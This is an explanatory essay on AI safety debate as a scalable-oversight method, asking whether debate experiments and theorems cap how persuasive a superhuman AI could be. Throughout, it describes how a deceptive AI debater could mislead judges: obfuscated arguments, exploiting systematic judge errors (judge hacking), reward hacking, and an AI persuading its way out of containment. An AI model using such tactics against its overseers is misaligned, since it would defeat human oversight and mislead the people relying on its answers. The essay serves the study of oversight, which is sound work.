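# Do AI debate results limit how persuasive a superhuman AI could be?

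## What would it mean for debate results to limit an AI's power to persuade?

AI safety debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. The judge is a human or a weaker AI model that could not reliably answer the question alone. The OpenAI paper *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, based on the claim that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

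Researchers have since tested debate on people and on models, with mixed but partly encouraging results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people read debates about scientific developments outside their expertise, and the share who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Such findings raise the possibility that greater intelligence would not bring unlimited power to mislead, if arguing for the truth is an advantage in debate and remains one as debaters get smarter. Whether the experiments support that conclusion depends on what counts as a limit and on who, if anyone, is arguing the other side.

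### Why have two AIs argue?

Developers train current AI models partly on human feedback, in which people judge whether a model's output is good. This works only as long as people can tell good output from bad. The problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors is called scalable oversight.

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a human can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. There are other tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, and their example is a simulated robot doing a backflip. For a third group, a person cannot tell good work from bad even after seeing the finished work, because the flaws are too subtle. A second AI could point out a flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong in a way the person cannot see, and so might a criticism of that criticism. In a debate, the AIs keep criticising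 each other's claims until they reach something the person can check.

"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move was good. But another copy of the program can answer with a countermove, the first copy can reply, and so on until the game ends, when the novice only has to count the score.

### One debate, from question to verdict

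Suppose a housing charity wants to know whether a tenant may leave a flat in June without paying a penalty. Both debaters have read the two-hundred-page lease, but the judge, a volunteer with ten minutes, has not. One debater answers yes, and the other correctly answers no.

The "yes" debater quotes clause 14, which lets tenants leave on sixty days' notice. The "no" debater replies that clause 2 restricts clause 14 to leases signed before 2020, and this tenant signed in 2022. The "yes" debater cites an amendment on page 180 that lifts the restriction. The "no" debater then quotes the amendment's last sentence, which lifts the restriction only for ground-floor shops. The volunteer knows that the tenant rents a flat, and rules for "no".

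The volunteer has read four short passages out of two hundred pages. Irving and colleagues say this is enough because a debate follows a single path through the very large tree of possible arguments, and each side has an incentive to choose the path that suits it best. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and a liar must defend whichever point the opponent chooses to attack. But the method is fragile. If the "no" debater had overlooked that last sentence, the volunteer would have ruled for "yes" and could not have noticed the mistake.

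In the original proposal, the verdict serves mainly as a training signal. Developers would reward winning debaters over many rounds, hoping the models learn to give answers they can defend. The finished model could then answer questions without a debate. The proposal also lets each debater choose its answer, and both may choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign one debater the false answer, which lets researchers count how often the judge accepts it.

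They usually compare that count with a condition called consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, nobody opposes it, and the judge may ask questions. In the lease example, the consultant quotes clause 14, the volunteer asks whether there are exceptions, and the consultant mentions the restriction and then the amendment that lifts it. Every quotation is genuine, but the volunteer does not know to ask about the amendment's last sentence. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), most everyday use of AI also has this structure, with a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The paper credits the baseline to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, who found that many errors by human judges happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

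In assigned consultancy, researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats open consultancy, where the consultant isn't forced to argue for false answers, as the cleaner baseline because the assigned version can make debate look better than it is. That objection is fair when comparing debate with an ordinary AI adviser. But the assigned version is more informative about how far an AI could mislead people, because a consultant arguing for a falsehood stands in for a deceptive model.

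### The dispute over returns to intelligence

People who think about advanced AI disagree sharply about how much additional persuasive power additional intelligence would buy.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that sealing a superhuman AI in a box would not contain it, because the AI could talk its way out. In *AI-Box Experiments* he suggests it could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". More recently, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claim in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as chess programs defeat the best human players, though that claim is about conflict in general, including persuasion. Irving and colleagues also granted that a strong misaligned AI might talk a person into something dangerous, and suggested keeping each statement short so that the opposing debater could expose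 the attempt before it worked.

Others on this side expect persuasion that is less like mind control. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that could convince an official that a longtime adviser was secretly undermining them, but could not convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. Another post, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, argues that a modest edge over humans would be enough for systems that already reach almost a billion people through chat interfaces.

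The opposing side expects persuasion to reach its limits fairly soon. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some tasks, including persuasion, involve a large amount of error that no skill can remove, and that humans already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes this prediction.

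The prediction covers only persuading people to act against their self-interest, which narrows it considerably. Someone asked to hand over their savings has a reason to be suspicious, but a judge who gives a false verdict about a lease or the safety of computer code loses nothing at that moment. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about self-interest even if overseers kept accepting false answers.

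In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace gives a different reason to expect limits. An AI can vastly surpass humans only at tasks with headroom, her term for room to improve on human performance, which noughts and crosses lacks. In other areas, she suggests, improvements on opposing sides might cancel out, so that "incredible virtual prosecutors meet incredible virtual defense attorneys" and the outcome doesn't change. She offers this as a possibility to rule out, and guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall.

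The case for limits on an AI's power to persuade rests on three things. A liar must explain away the facts, an audience's interests and suspicions make it hard to persuade, and rivals can argue the other side. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a prosecutor and a defence attorney offset each other only if both appear and both are skilled.

### Three kinds of persuasive power

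"How persuasive is this AI?" is therefore an incomplete question until someone specifies the opposition.

One-sided persuasion is an attempt to change someone's belief with no opponent present. Consultancy and most studies of political persuasion measure it. In the newsletter *Import AI 462* (2026), Jack Clark describes one such study, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans on policy issues and charitable giving. This is strong evidence about what an AI can do alone with a person, but it doesn't show how many of those people would have changed their minds if an equally good AI had argued the opposite case.

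Most debate experiments measure persuasion against an equally able opponent. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) calculated a judge's accuracy from debates between two copies of the same model, and Carro and colleagues also drew both debaters from one model. The original proposal, by Irving and colleagues, depends on this matching. They warn that if one debater is too strong, it may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute.

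That warning is about persuasion against a weaker opponent. This could happen if a company had an older model it trusts argue against a newer one it doesn't trust, or if the only available critics were human.

A result about one of these need not hold for another, and Khan and colleagues found direct evidence of this. They made models more persuasive by generating many candidate arguments and keeping the one that a separate model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate when two of these more persuasive models debated each other, but less accurate when a single one acted as a consultant.

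The gap between matched and unmatched debates is easiest to see with numbers. Khan and colleagues estimate debater skill with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In a simplified version of their model, let *H* be the honest debater's rating, *L* the liar's rating, and *T* a bonus in rating points for arguing the true answer. The chance of a false verdict is then

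1 / (1 + 10^((H + T − L)/400)).

If the bonus were 100 points, an invented figure, the liar would win 36% of debates between equally skilled debaters, because *H* and *L* cancel. This would hold whether both debaters were mediocre or superhuman. If only the liar improved, it would win 85% of debates with a lead of 400 points and 98% with a lead of 800. The honest debater would therefore win most evenly matched debates at every skill level, but a sufficiently superior liar could still get nearly any verdict it wanted.

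The formula assumes that a bigger lead always brings more wins, so it cannot show that the real world works this way. Some questions may be so easy to check that no lead would help. But the arithmetic does show that results from evenly matched debates, however good and stable, are compatible with almost unlimited power over a weaker opponent.

### What a limit would look like

A limit on persuasion is a cap on how often a judge can reach a false verdict, however capable the persuader becomes. For a given judge and kind of question, *f*(*s*) is the probability of a false verdict when a persuader of ability *s* argues for a false answer. A limit exists if *f*(*s*) stays at or below some level *c*, itself below 100%, for every value of *s*.

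The definition has to specify the opponent. In a matched debate, the opponent's ability rises with *s*. In an unmatched debate, it stays fixed as *s* grows, and in one-sided persuasion there is no opponent. Each case has a different curve, which may or may not level off.

A low error rate with today's AIs doesn't show how often judges would err with more capable ones. If judges now reached a false verdict in 5% of debates, the rate might stay at 5% as AIs improved, rise to 20% and level off, or approach 100% once persuaders passed some threshold. Measurements across a wide range of ability, with the judge held fixed, are better evidence. But even if the error rate were flat across that range, we would need a reason to expect it to stay flat for more capable models. Theoretical computer science can sometimes provide one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites formal analyses,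 both of debate and of protocols with a single AI, that prove guarantees against dishonest systems, though the human's role in them differs from that of someone weighing one model's answer.

An improvement over a baseline isn't a limit either. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people judged more accurately after reading debates, while those who questioned a single consultant did not (51.25% correct before, 48.75% after). But about 42% of the verdicts after a debate were still wrong, and the experiment used debaters of only one level of ability, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes as debaters become more capable.

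Matched debates can also cap the rate of false verdicts at a level too high to be useful. If a judge cannot tell good arguments from bad, two copies of one model should each win about half the time, so false verdicts will stay near 50% no matter how capable both copies become. The rate can exceed 50% where the judge's own errors favour the lie, for instance where the judge believed it before the debate. Carro and colleagues call a debater's exploitation of such errors judge hacking. A useful cap would need to be well below 50%, and to hold on the questions where the judge is biased as well as on average.

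How far below depends on what the verdict is for. A training signal can still be useful with a fair number of mistakes, provided that honesty wins more often than lying on each kind of question the model will face. A decision about whether to give an AI control of something important allows fewer mistakes. If a persuader had a 10% chance of securing a false verdict on each of ten independent attempts, it would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

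## Is a lie easier to refute than to construct?

If lying in a debate were harder than refuting a lie at every level of ability, there would be a limit on how often evenly matched debates end in false verdicts. Irving and colleagues supported the claim that lying is harder with an informal argument and an analogy from the mathematics of computation, but they considered whether it holds in any particular setting a question for experiment. Theorists have since made the analogy much more precise, and have also found situations in which a liar can beat an equally able opponent.

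### How a dispute narrows

A false conclusion cannot follow by valid steps from true premises, so any argument for a false answer must contain a false statement or a bad inference. The opponent challenges the point that looks weakest. The liar then has to support that point, and because it is false, the new support also contains an error. Each exchange concerns a narrower claim than the one before, as in the lease dispute, until the judge can check the point directly. An honest debater who is challenged in the same way can always answer with something true.

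Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. Bob asks her to divide the total between the two halves of the range. There are four primes from 1 to 8 and two from 9 to 16, so she has to misstate at least one count to reach seven. She says four and three, and Bob challenges the three. She then claims one prime from 9 to 12, which is true, and two from 13 to 16, which is false. Bob challenges the two, and Alice claims one prime from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob challenges the second of these, so Alice has to name either 15 or 16 as a prime. She names 15, and the judge can see that she is wrong because 15 is divisible by 3.

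Each split halves the range, so four splits settled a dispute about sixteen numbers, and thirty would settle one about a billion. The judge only has to add small groups of numbers and test a single number at the end. A false total always leaves a falsehood in at least one half, so Bob could always catch Alice if he knew which half it was in.

Debates about everyday questions are harder to settle. The volunteer judging the lease dispute might have felt sure of the answer after any of the quotations, and then changed their mind after the next. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debate therefore continues until one side resigns because it expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

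The argument also needs AI safety debate's rule that exposing one flaw is enough to win. Ordinary debating contests instead penalise speakers for leaving points unanswered, so a liar could make twenty bad claims and win because the opponent had time to answer only five. Irving and colleagues worry that people may find the rule unnatural. If a liar makes one moving point and one dull point, and the opponent refutes the dull one, the judge may still believe the moving one.

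The 2018 paper included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the digit, and one argued for its true label while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, six in total, to an image classifier that could not see the rest of the image. This classifier acted as the judge and decided which of the two labels fitted better. Without a debate, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. With debate, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine false labels to win an image. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

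The liar did much better when it did not have to commit to a label in advance, and the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This fits the argument, because a liar who can change the story never has to defend the point under attack. But random pixels are an easy comparison to beat, and one program choosing pixels alone might also have beaten them. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a later version of the experiment, adds consultancy as a comparison and lets each method reveal the same amount of the image.

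### What the theorems prove

A procedure is polynomial-time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists usually count such procedures as feasible. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a polynomial-time procedure *H*, which takes a question *q* and some statements and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". They put no limit on what the debaters could compute.

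What such a judge can decide depends on how much debate it hears. With no debaters, it can decide the questions in a class called P, which a polynomial-time procedure can answer alone. With one helper, who supplies a statement *x*, it can decide the questions in NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. A completed sudoku is a familiar example. If an opponent can then reply with a statement *y*, the judge can decide questions of the form

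there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Here Alice wins only if there is a statement she can make that holds up for every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the outcome of a simulation that runs for exponentially many steps.

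The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. With optimal debaters, a weak judge can therefore decide problems it probably couldn't solve alone. But the theorem depends on choosing a judge to suit the problem, and human judges already have their own habits of reasoning. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

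A polynomial-time judge might still have a lot to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate transcript together, that a judge must inspect to guarantee a correct verdict when the honest debater plays optimally. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must inspect at least log₂ *n* bits. A fixed multiple of log *n* is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint for each input length.

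The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. Alice writes out an entire computation, including the output of every logic gate. Bob either accepts it or gives the address of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, looks up the gate's output and two inputs, and checks whether Bob is right. For a computation with *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, so the judge could settle a dispute about a billion gates by reading 33 bits.

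In the paper's example, an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That is a little optimistic, because 20 is the lower bound for an input of this size and the theorem allows a multiple of it. If the full procedure for checking a debate needed *n*³ gates, the bound would be about 63 bits, still a tiny fraction of the input.

The debaters do nearly all the work for the judge. Alice writes a transcript that may be enormous, and Bob has to find the bad gate in it. The verdict then depends on that one gate, so if the judge misreads it, nothing else in the transcript will correct the mistake.

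### What the proofs take for granted

Both theorems assume optimal play, so the honest debater never overlooks a winning reply, but real systems will overlook some. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would still try to be honest and would only occasionally miss an argument, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

The theorems also give both debaters unlimited computing power, which is a stronger assumption than equal ability. With unlimited power, Bob can find any error Alice has hidden. If their abilities were equal but finite, he might not, because hiding an error can take less work than finding it.

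A further assumption is that the judge decides the last step correctly. In the mathematics this is true by definition, since *H* sets the standard for the right verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. They leave open whether people are above that threshold. They worry most about belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion.

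A debater can refute a lie correctly and still lose. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 24 debates in which the strongest AI judge in the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic problems, and in eleven of those the judge went wrong because it made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the liar's argument, but the judge failed to use that information. AI judges have improved a great deal since then, but so have AI debaters, and debate is meant for cases where the judge is the weaker reasoner.

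Even the opening premise, that a false conclusion needs a false step, has exceptions. Suppose Alice has to simulate a company's next ten months, each with a one-in-five chance of a bad result. She presents ten bad months in a row. No single month is implausible, so Bob has no step to challenge, yet the whole sequence has a probability of about one in ten million. Irving and colleagues recognised this problem for simulations that involve chance. Sometimes an honest debater could expose the trick by naming a quantity that changes suspiciously, but they did not believe such a quantity always exists.

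### When the judge cannot hear enough

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple mathematical model of debate that shows what can go wrong when debates are too short. In a feature debate, the world is a long list of facts, called features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Each debater answers a question about some quantity that depends on the features, such as the average of a hundred of them. The debaters then take turns revealing one feature at a time, *N* features each. They choose which features to reveal, but Kovařík and Carey assume they report the values truthfully, because the opponent would point out a lie and the judge would check and punish it.

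The judge in this model is close to ideal. It starts with accurate expectations about the world, updates them correctly on each revealed feature, and ends with an estimate *f̂*. If the debaters' answers are *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater's score is

|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|,

and the second debater's score is the negative of this. Each debater therefore wants to be closer than the other to the judge's final estimate. Whether that estimate is also close to the truth depends on the debate.

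Kovařík and Carey prove that, under optimal play, the debate's outcome equals the truth if the answer depends on no more than *N* features, where *N* is the number each debater can reveal. Either debater could then reveal everything relevant alone, so the other gains nothing by distracting the judge or stalling. If the answer depends on more than *N* features, the error can be large.

Suppose a bridge has had a hundred equally important inspections, ninety of them favourable. The judge assumes each inspection is as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, and each debater can reveal ten. One debater reveals ten favourable inspections and the other reveals all ten unfavourable ones. The judge expects half of the remaining eighty to be favourable, so it estimates that 50% of all the inspections were. It would have reached the same estimate if only sixty had been favourable. Neither debater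 misreported anything, but the judge did not account for how the debaters chose what to reveal, so it missed how one-sided the evidence was.

A debate with fewer restrictions could avoid this. The honest side would state that ninety of the hundred inspections were favourable and invite the opponent to dispute the total. The two sides could then split the total in half repeatedly, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. Irving and colleagues propose this way of combining evidence. They say it works perfectly when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general. Feature debates therefore exaggerate the harm of a short debate for questions that divide neatly into parts. They may be a fair model of questions where the meaning of each piece of evidence depends on the rest, such as whether someone is trustworthy.

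A related objection is that a misleading claim is often much shorter than its correction. "27% of patients die at hospital A and 6% at hospital B" takes a few seconds to say and makes B sound much safer. Suppose A treats 900 severely ill patients, of whom 270 die, and 100 mildly ill ones, of whom one dies. B treats 100 severely ill patients, of whom 40 die, and 900 mildly ill ones, of whom 18 die. Hospital A has the lower death rate in both groups and looks worse overall only because it treats far more of the severely ill patients. Explaining this takes a paragraph, and a listener new to the idea may not follow it.

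Debate partly solves this problem because the honest side does not need to give the whole explanation. It can ask which hospital has the lower death rate among severely ill patients. The liar must either concede that it is hospital A or misstate a number that the judge can look up. If the honest side asks the same question about mildly ill patients, the liar can then defend only the overall rates. The correction is now short enough, but it works only if the judge accepts that the hospitals should be compared on patients who are similarly ill.

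Unfamiliar ideas are therefore a greater difficulty than length. Irving and colleagues point out that a debater who needs an unfamiliar method of reasoning must first convince the judge that the method is sound, which might be impossible. But they also point out that a judge who has never studied the relevant mathematics can often check the form of an inference. If both debaters agree that every "forgetful functor" has exactly one "left adjoint", and that a given object is the left adjoint of a given forgetful functor, the judge can conclude that no other object is, without knowing what either term means. Whether people can do this reliably in a real dispute is an open question.

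Smarter debaters would not necessarily solve the problem, because while an honest debater could explain things more clearly, a liar could search through more falsehoods for one that the judge lacks the concepts to see through. Debates in experiments are also short. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words, to keep the attention of human judges, so a correction that needed a page would not have fit.

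Letting debaters argue that such a question is too hard to settle could prevent some false verdicts. In Irving and colleagues' version, the judge rewards a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. If a debate about a game can last only 100 moves, for instance, Alice can claim that 100 moves won't decide it, and prove this by holding out for that long. Bob wins if he can finish the game sooner. Some false verdicts would then become refusals to give a verdict, which are much safer. But debate would be useless if the winning strategy were always to say that nobody can know, and observers might be unable to tell when a plea of ignorance was unjustified.

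### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020, the researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more serious problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A debater knows or suspects that such an argument is wrong, but no debater can feasibly find the flaw.

For example, let *M* be the product of two 300-digit prime numbers. Alice falsely claims that *M* is prime. Bob knows this is false, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its divisors. To support her claim, Alice splits the possible divisors, up to the square root of *M*, into a lower half and an upper half. She claims that the lower half contains no divisor of *M*, and that the upper half contains none either. One of these two claims is false, but Bob cannot tell which. Finding out would get him closer to factoring *M*, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor numbers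 of this size.

So Bob has to guess which half of the range contains a divisor. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range that contains no divisor, and every statement Alice makes after that is true. If he guesses right, she splits the range again and he has to guess again. His chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and about a thousand splits would still remain. The debate will almost certainly end with the judge correctly confirming that some number does not divide *M*, and ruling for Alice.

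Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. She needed no more ability than Bob, only a false claim and a way to split it into pieces. In this example, the original claim fails even though the debaters are equally able and the judge makes no mistake.

In this case, Bob could instead argue from the fast test and lead the judge through its steps. But the example stands for situations where the honest debater cannot break down the grounds for an answer into steps the judge can follow, even though those grounds are good. An experienced doctor, for example, may be confident that a diagnosis is wrong without being able to say which part of a long argument for it is mistaken. Much of what AI models know may be like this, because they learn it by training on large amounts of data rather than by working through explicit arguments.

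The judge also cannot solve the problem by ruling against every long argument that the opponent says must contain a flaw. A lying opponent could say the same about a sound long argument, and the judge would hear the same exchange in both cases.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have developed two replies. The first, from 2023, is doubly-efficient debate. Carro and colleagues describe it as a contest in which two polynomial-time debaters try to convince an even more efficient judge. It is an important advance on the 2018 theorem because it guarantees that the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation to win, even against a liar with far more.

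The guarantee requires the true answer to have a complete supporting argument that the honest debater can write out in a feasible amount of time and whose steps a person could check. When the liar challenges a step, the honest debater can then show how it follows from the earlier ones. Bob could use this method to defend his fast test for primes, but the doctor has no such argument to write out. The guarantee also relies on correct human judgements where a step calls for one, so it limits the advantage of superior calculation but not the advantage of knowing the judge's weaknesses.

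*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers the second reply, which changes the opponent's task. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to identify the false one. Alice then chooses one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

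When Alice splits the possible divisors of *M* in two, Bob knows that one half contains a divisor but not which half, so he can give each of her two statements a 50% chance of being true. Alice could win the original game without knowing where the flaw was. To win now, she has to show whether one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and she can't do this without knowing where the divisor is.

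This protocol allows an honest debater to win with roughly as much computing power as the liar has, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not change the conclusion much. A chain of a thousand necessary steps is unstable. If the steps are independent and each has a 99.99% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 90% chance, but this falls to about 37% if each step has a 99.9% chance. We can't expect any estimator to tell those two step probabilities apart reliably.

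An honest debater using prover-estimator debate therefore has to find an argument that doesn't depend on every step, such as one with several independent lines of support. It is unclear how many important truths have arguments like that. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, while a good historical or scientific case usually survives the loss of one piece of evidence. So under the two protocols, the refutation argument holds for questions whose answers have the right kind of support, but it remains unproven for others.

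### When the judge gets the last step wrong

Protocols that prevent obfuscation still rely on the judge at the end. Occasional random mistakes do limited harm because the designers can ask again, or ask more people, and take the most common answer. Systematic mistakes are worse. If a judge always gets the same claim wrong, asking again does not help, and a debater who knows this can steer the debate towards that claim. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win.

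The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits contained an early example. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly across the digits. In debate, the liar's successes were concentrated on false claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The honest program could not show the judge an empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke. The liar found this weakness by searching for winning moves with full access to the judge, and did not need to understand it. Models can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that adding a debate opponent reduces the problem.

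A liar can defeat a long, honest argument even when the judge has a low error rate. Suppose an honest debater presents an argument with 200 steps, and the judge would wrongly reject 1% of such steps if the liar challenged them, with each error independent of the others. The chance that the judge would decide all 200 steps correctly is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so there is about an 87% chance that the liar could successfully attack at least one true step. The liar can go straight to that step, because the same rule lets either debater attack the weakest point of the other's argument.

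The 87% is the chance that an opening exists, but the liar still has to find it. A liar with no insight into the judge would pick a step at random and win 1% of the time, while one who could predict the judge perfectly would win 87% of the time. A liar who got better at predicting the judge could therefore cause many more false verdicts, even if the judge stayed just as reliable.

An equally able honest debater can also predict the judge, and might avoid the danger by choosing a different argument. If the truth had ten separate arguments of 200 steps each, with no steps in common, the chance that all ten had an opening would be about 24%. A single 20-step argument would help more, since its chance of an opening is about 18%. How much the liar gains therefore depends on whether the truth has a short proof or many separate ones, which is close to the condition that prover-estimator debate needs.

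*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a form of debate designed to tolerate these errors. The post assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may replace the human judge's answers with his own on up to a fraction ε of the questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in any such fraction of the questions, so she will sometimes fail to establish a true statement.

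The fraction depends on which questions are counted, and the post identifies this as a weakness. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but the questions at the end of a debate are not a normal sample. Skilled debaters may steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within the 1% people get wrong. One percent of a million ordinary questions is 10,000, which could easily include every question that matters to a particular debate.

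Choosing ε is also difficult, because many of the questions where oversight matters have no known answers to compare with people's judgements. The discussion below the post includes two suggestions: using larger and more expert teams to check a sample, or increasing ε until the system stops making useful progress and then reducing it slightly. The second method would measure how cautious developers can be before useful progress stops, rather than how often people are wrong.

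Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose a jury of diverse judges as a remedy. If three judges each misjudge 1% of claims, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will misjudge only about 0.03%. In the example with 200 steps, the chance of an opening falls from 87% to about 6%. But if all three judges have half of their errors in common, the chance is still about 64%.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for this effect. For a panel of *K* judges who each have an error rate *e*, with an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

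(1/*K*) · *e*(1 − *e*) · [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*].

The variance is inversely proportional to the number of judges when *ρ* is 0, but extra judges don't reduce it when *ρ* is 1. Experiments with juries have had mixed results so far. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

The members of a diverse jury also need to differ in the errors that a liar could exploit. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata regard a jury's worst-case reliability as crucial, across all the claims that an adversary could steer it towards. Jurors who disagree about most things may still share the few errors that a capable liar would look for. For example, people of very different backgrounds and opinions see the same optical illusions, and many make the same mistakes about probability.

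## Do judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive?

Only experiments can show how often real judges make such mistakes. The most encouraging ones, from 2023 and 2024, are the source of the claim that judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. If that held at every level of skill, judges would reach false verdicts in evenly matched debates less often as AIs improved.

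Earlier results gave little reason to expect this. In two 2022 studies, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people short written arguments for opposing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. The arguments did not make the readers significantly more accurate.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The first clearly positive result came from human debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debating team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words and argued for opposing answers to a question about it. The judge could not see the story and had to depend on what the debaters chose to reveal, a set-up researchers call information asymmetry. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was little help. In 91% of debates,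 the judge began by giving each answer a chance of between 45% and 55%.

A debater could write 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they were real. Judges chose when to stop and lost a small part of their score for each extra round. In consultancy, the single expert had twice as much space per turn, so judges could see the same amount of text per round in both conditions.

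Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, judges believed the consultant 40% of the time. On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story.

Michael and colleagues then repeated both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. With the skilled human experts, accuracy had been six points higher in debate and six points lower in consultancy. This was the first sign that greater skill in arguing might make judges more accurate when there is an opponent and less accurate when there isn't.

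This was weak evidence, because the comparison had only two levels of skill and the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from either of the human results. GPT-4 also had failings that are little evidence about persuasion in general. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It lied so poorly that judges were more accurate when it was a consultant arguing for the wrong answer (87% correct) than for the right one (74%).

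Judges' mistakes give a better reason to expect the two trends. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a false verdict, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and a more skilled debater would make this mistake less often. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a false verdict, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would hide it better.

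But this kind of analysis will notice more mistakes by honest debaters than by dishonest ones. A researcher who has the story can see which quotation the honest debater should have used. To spot a dishonest debater's mistake, the researcher would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and say there may be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters never found.

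### Rating twenty debaters

Khan and colleagues compared twenty levels of skill instead of two. They took questions from the same collection of stories, QuALITY, and kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that fewer than half of readers had answered correctly in 45 seconds. Each debate set the right answer against the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting. The debaters wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds. A program compared their quotations with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those.

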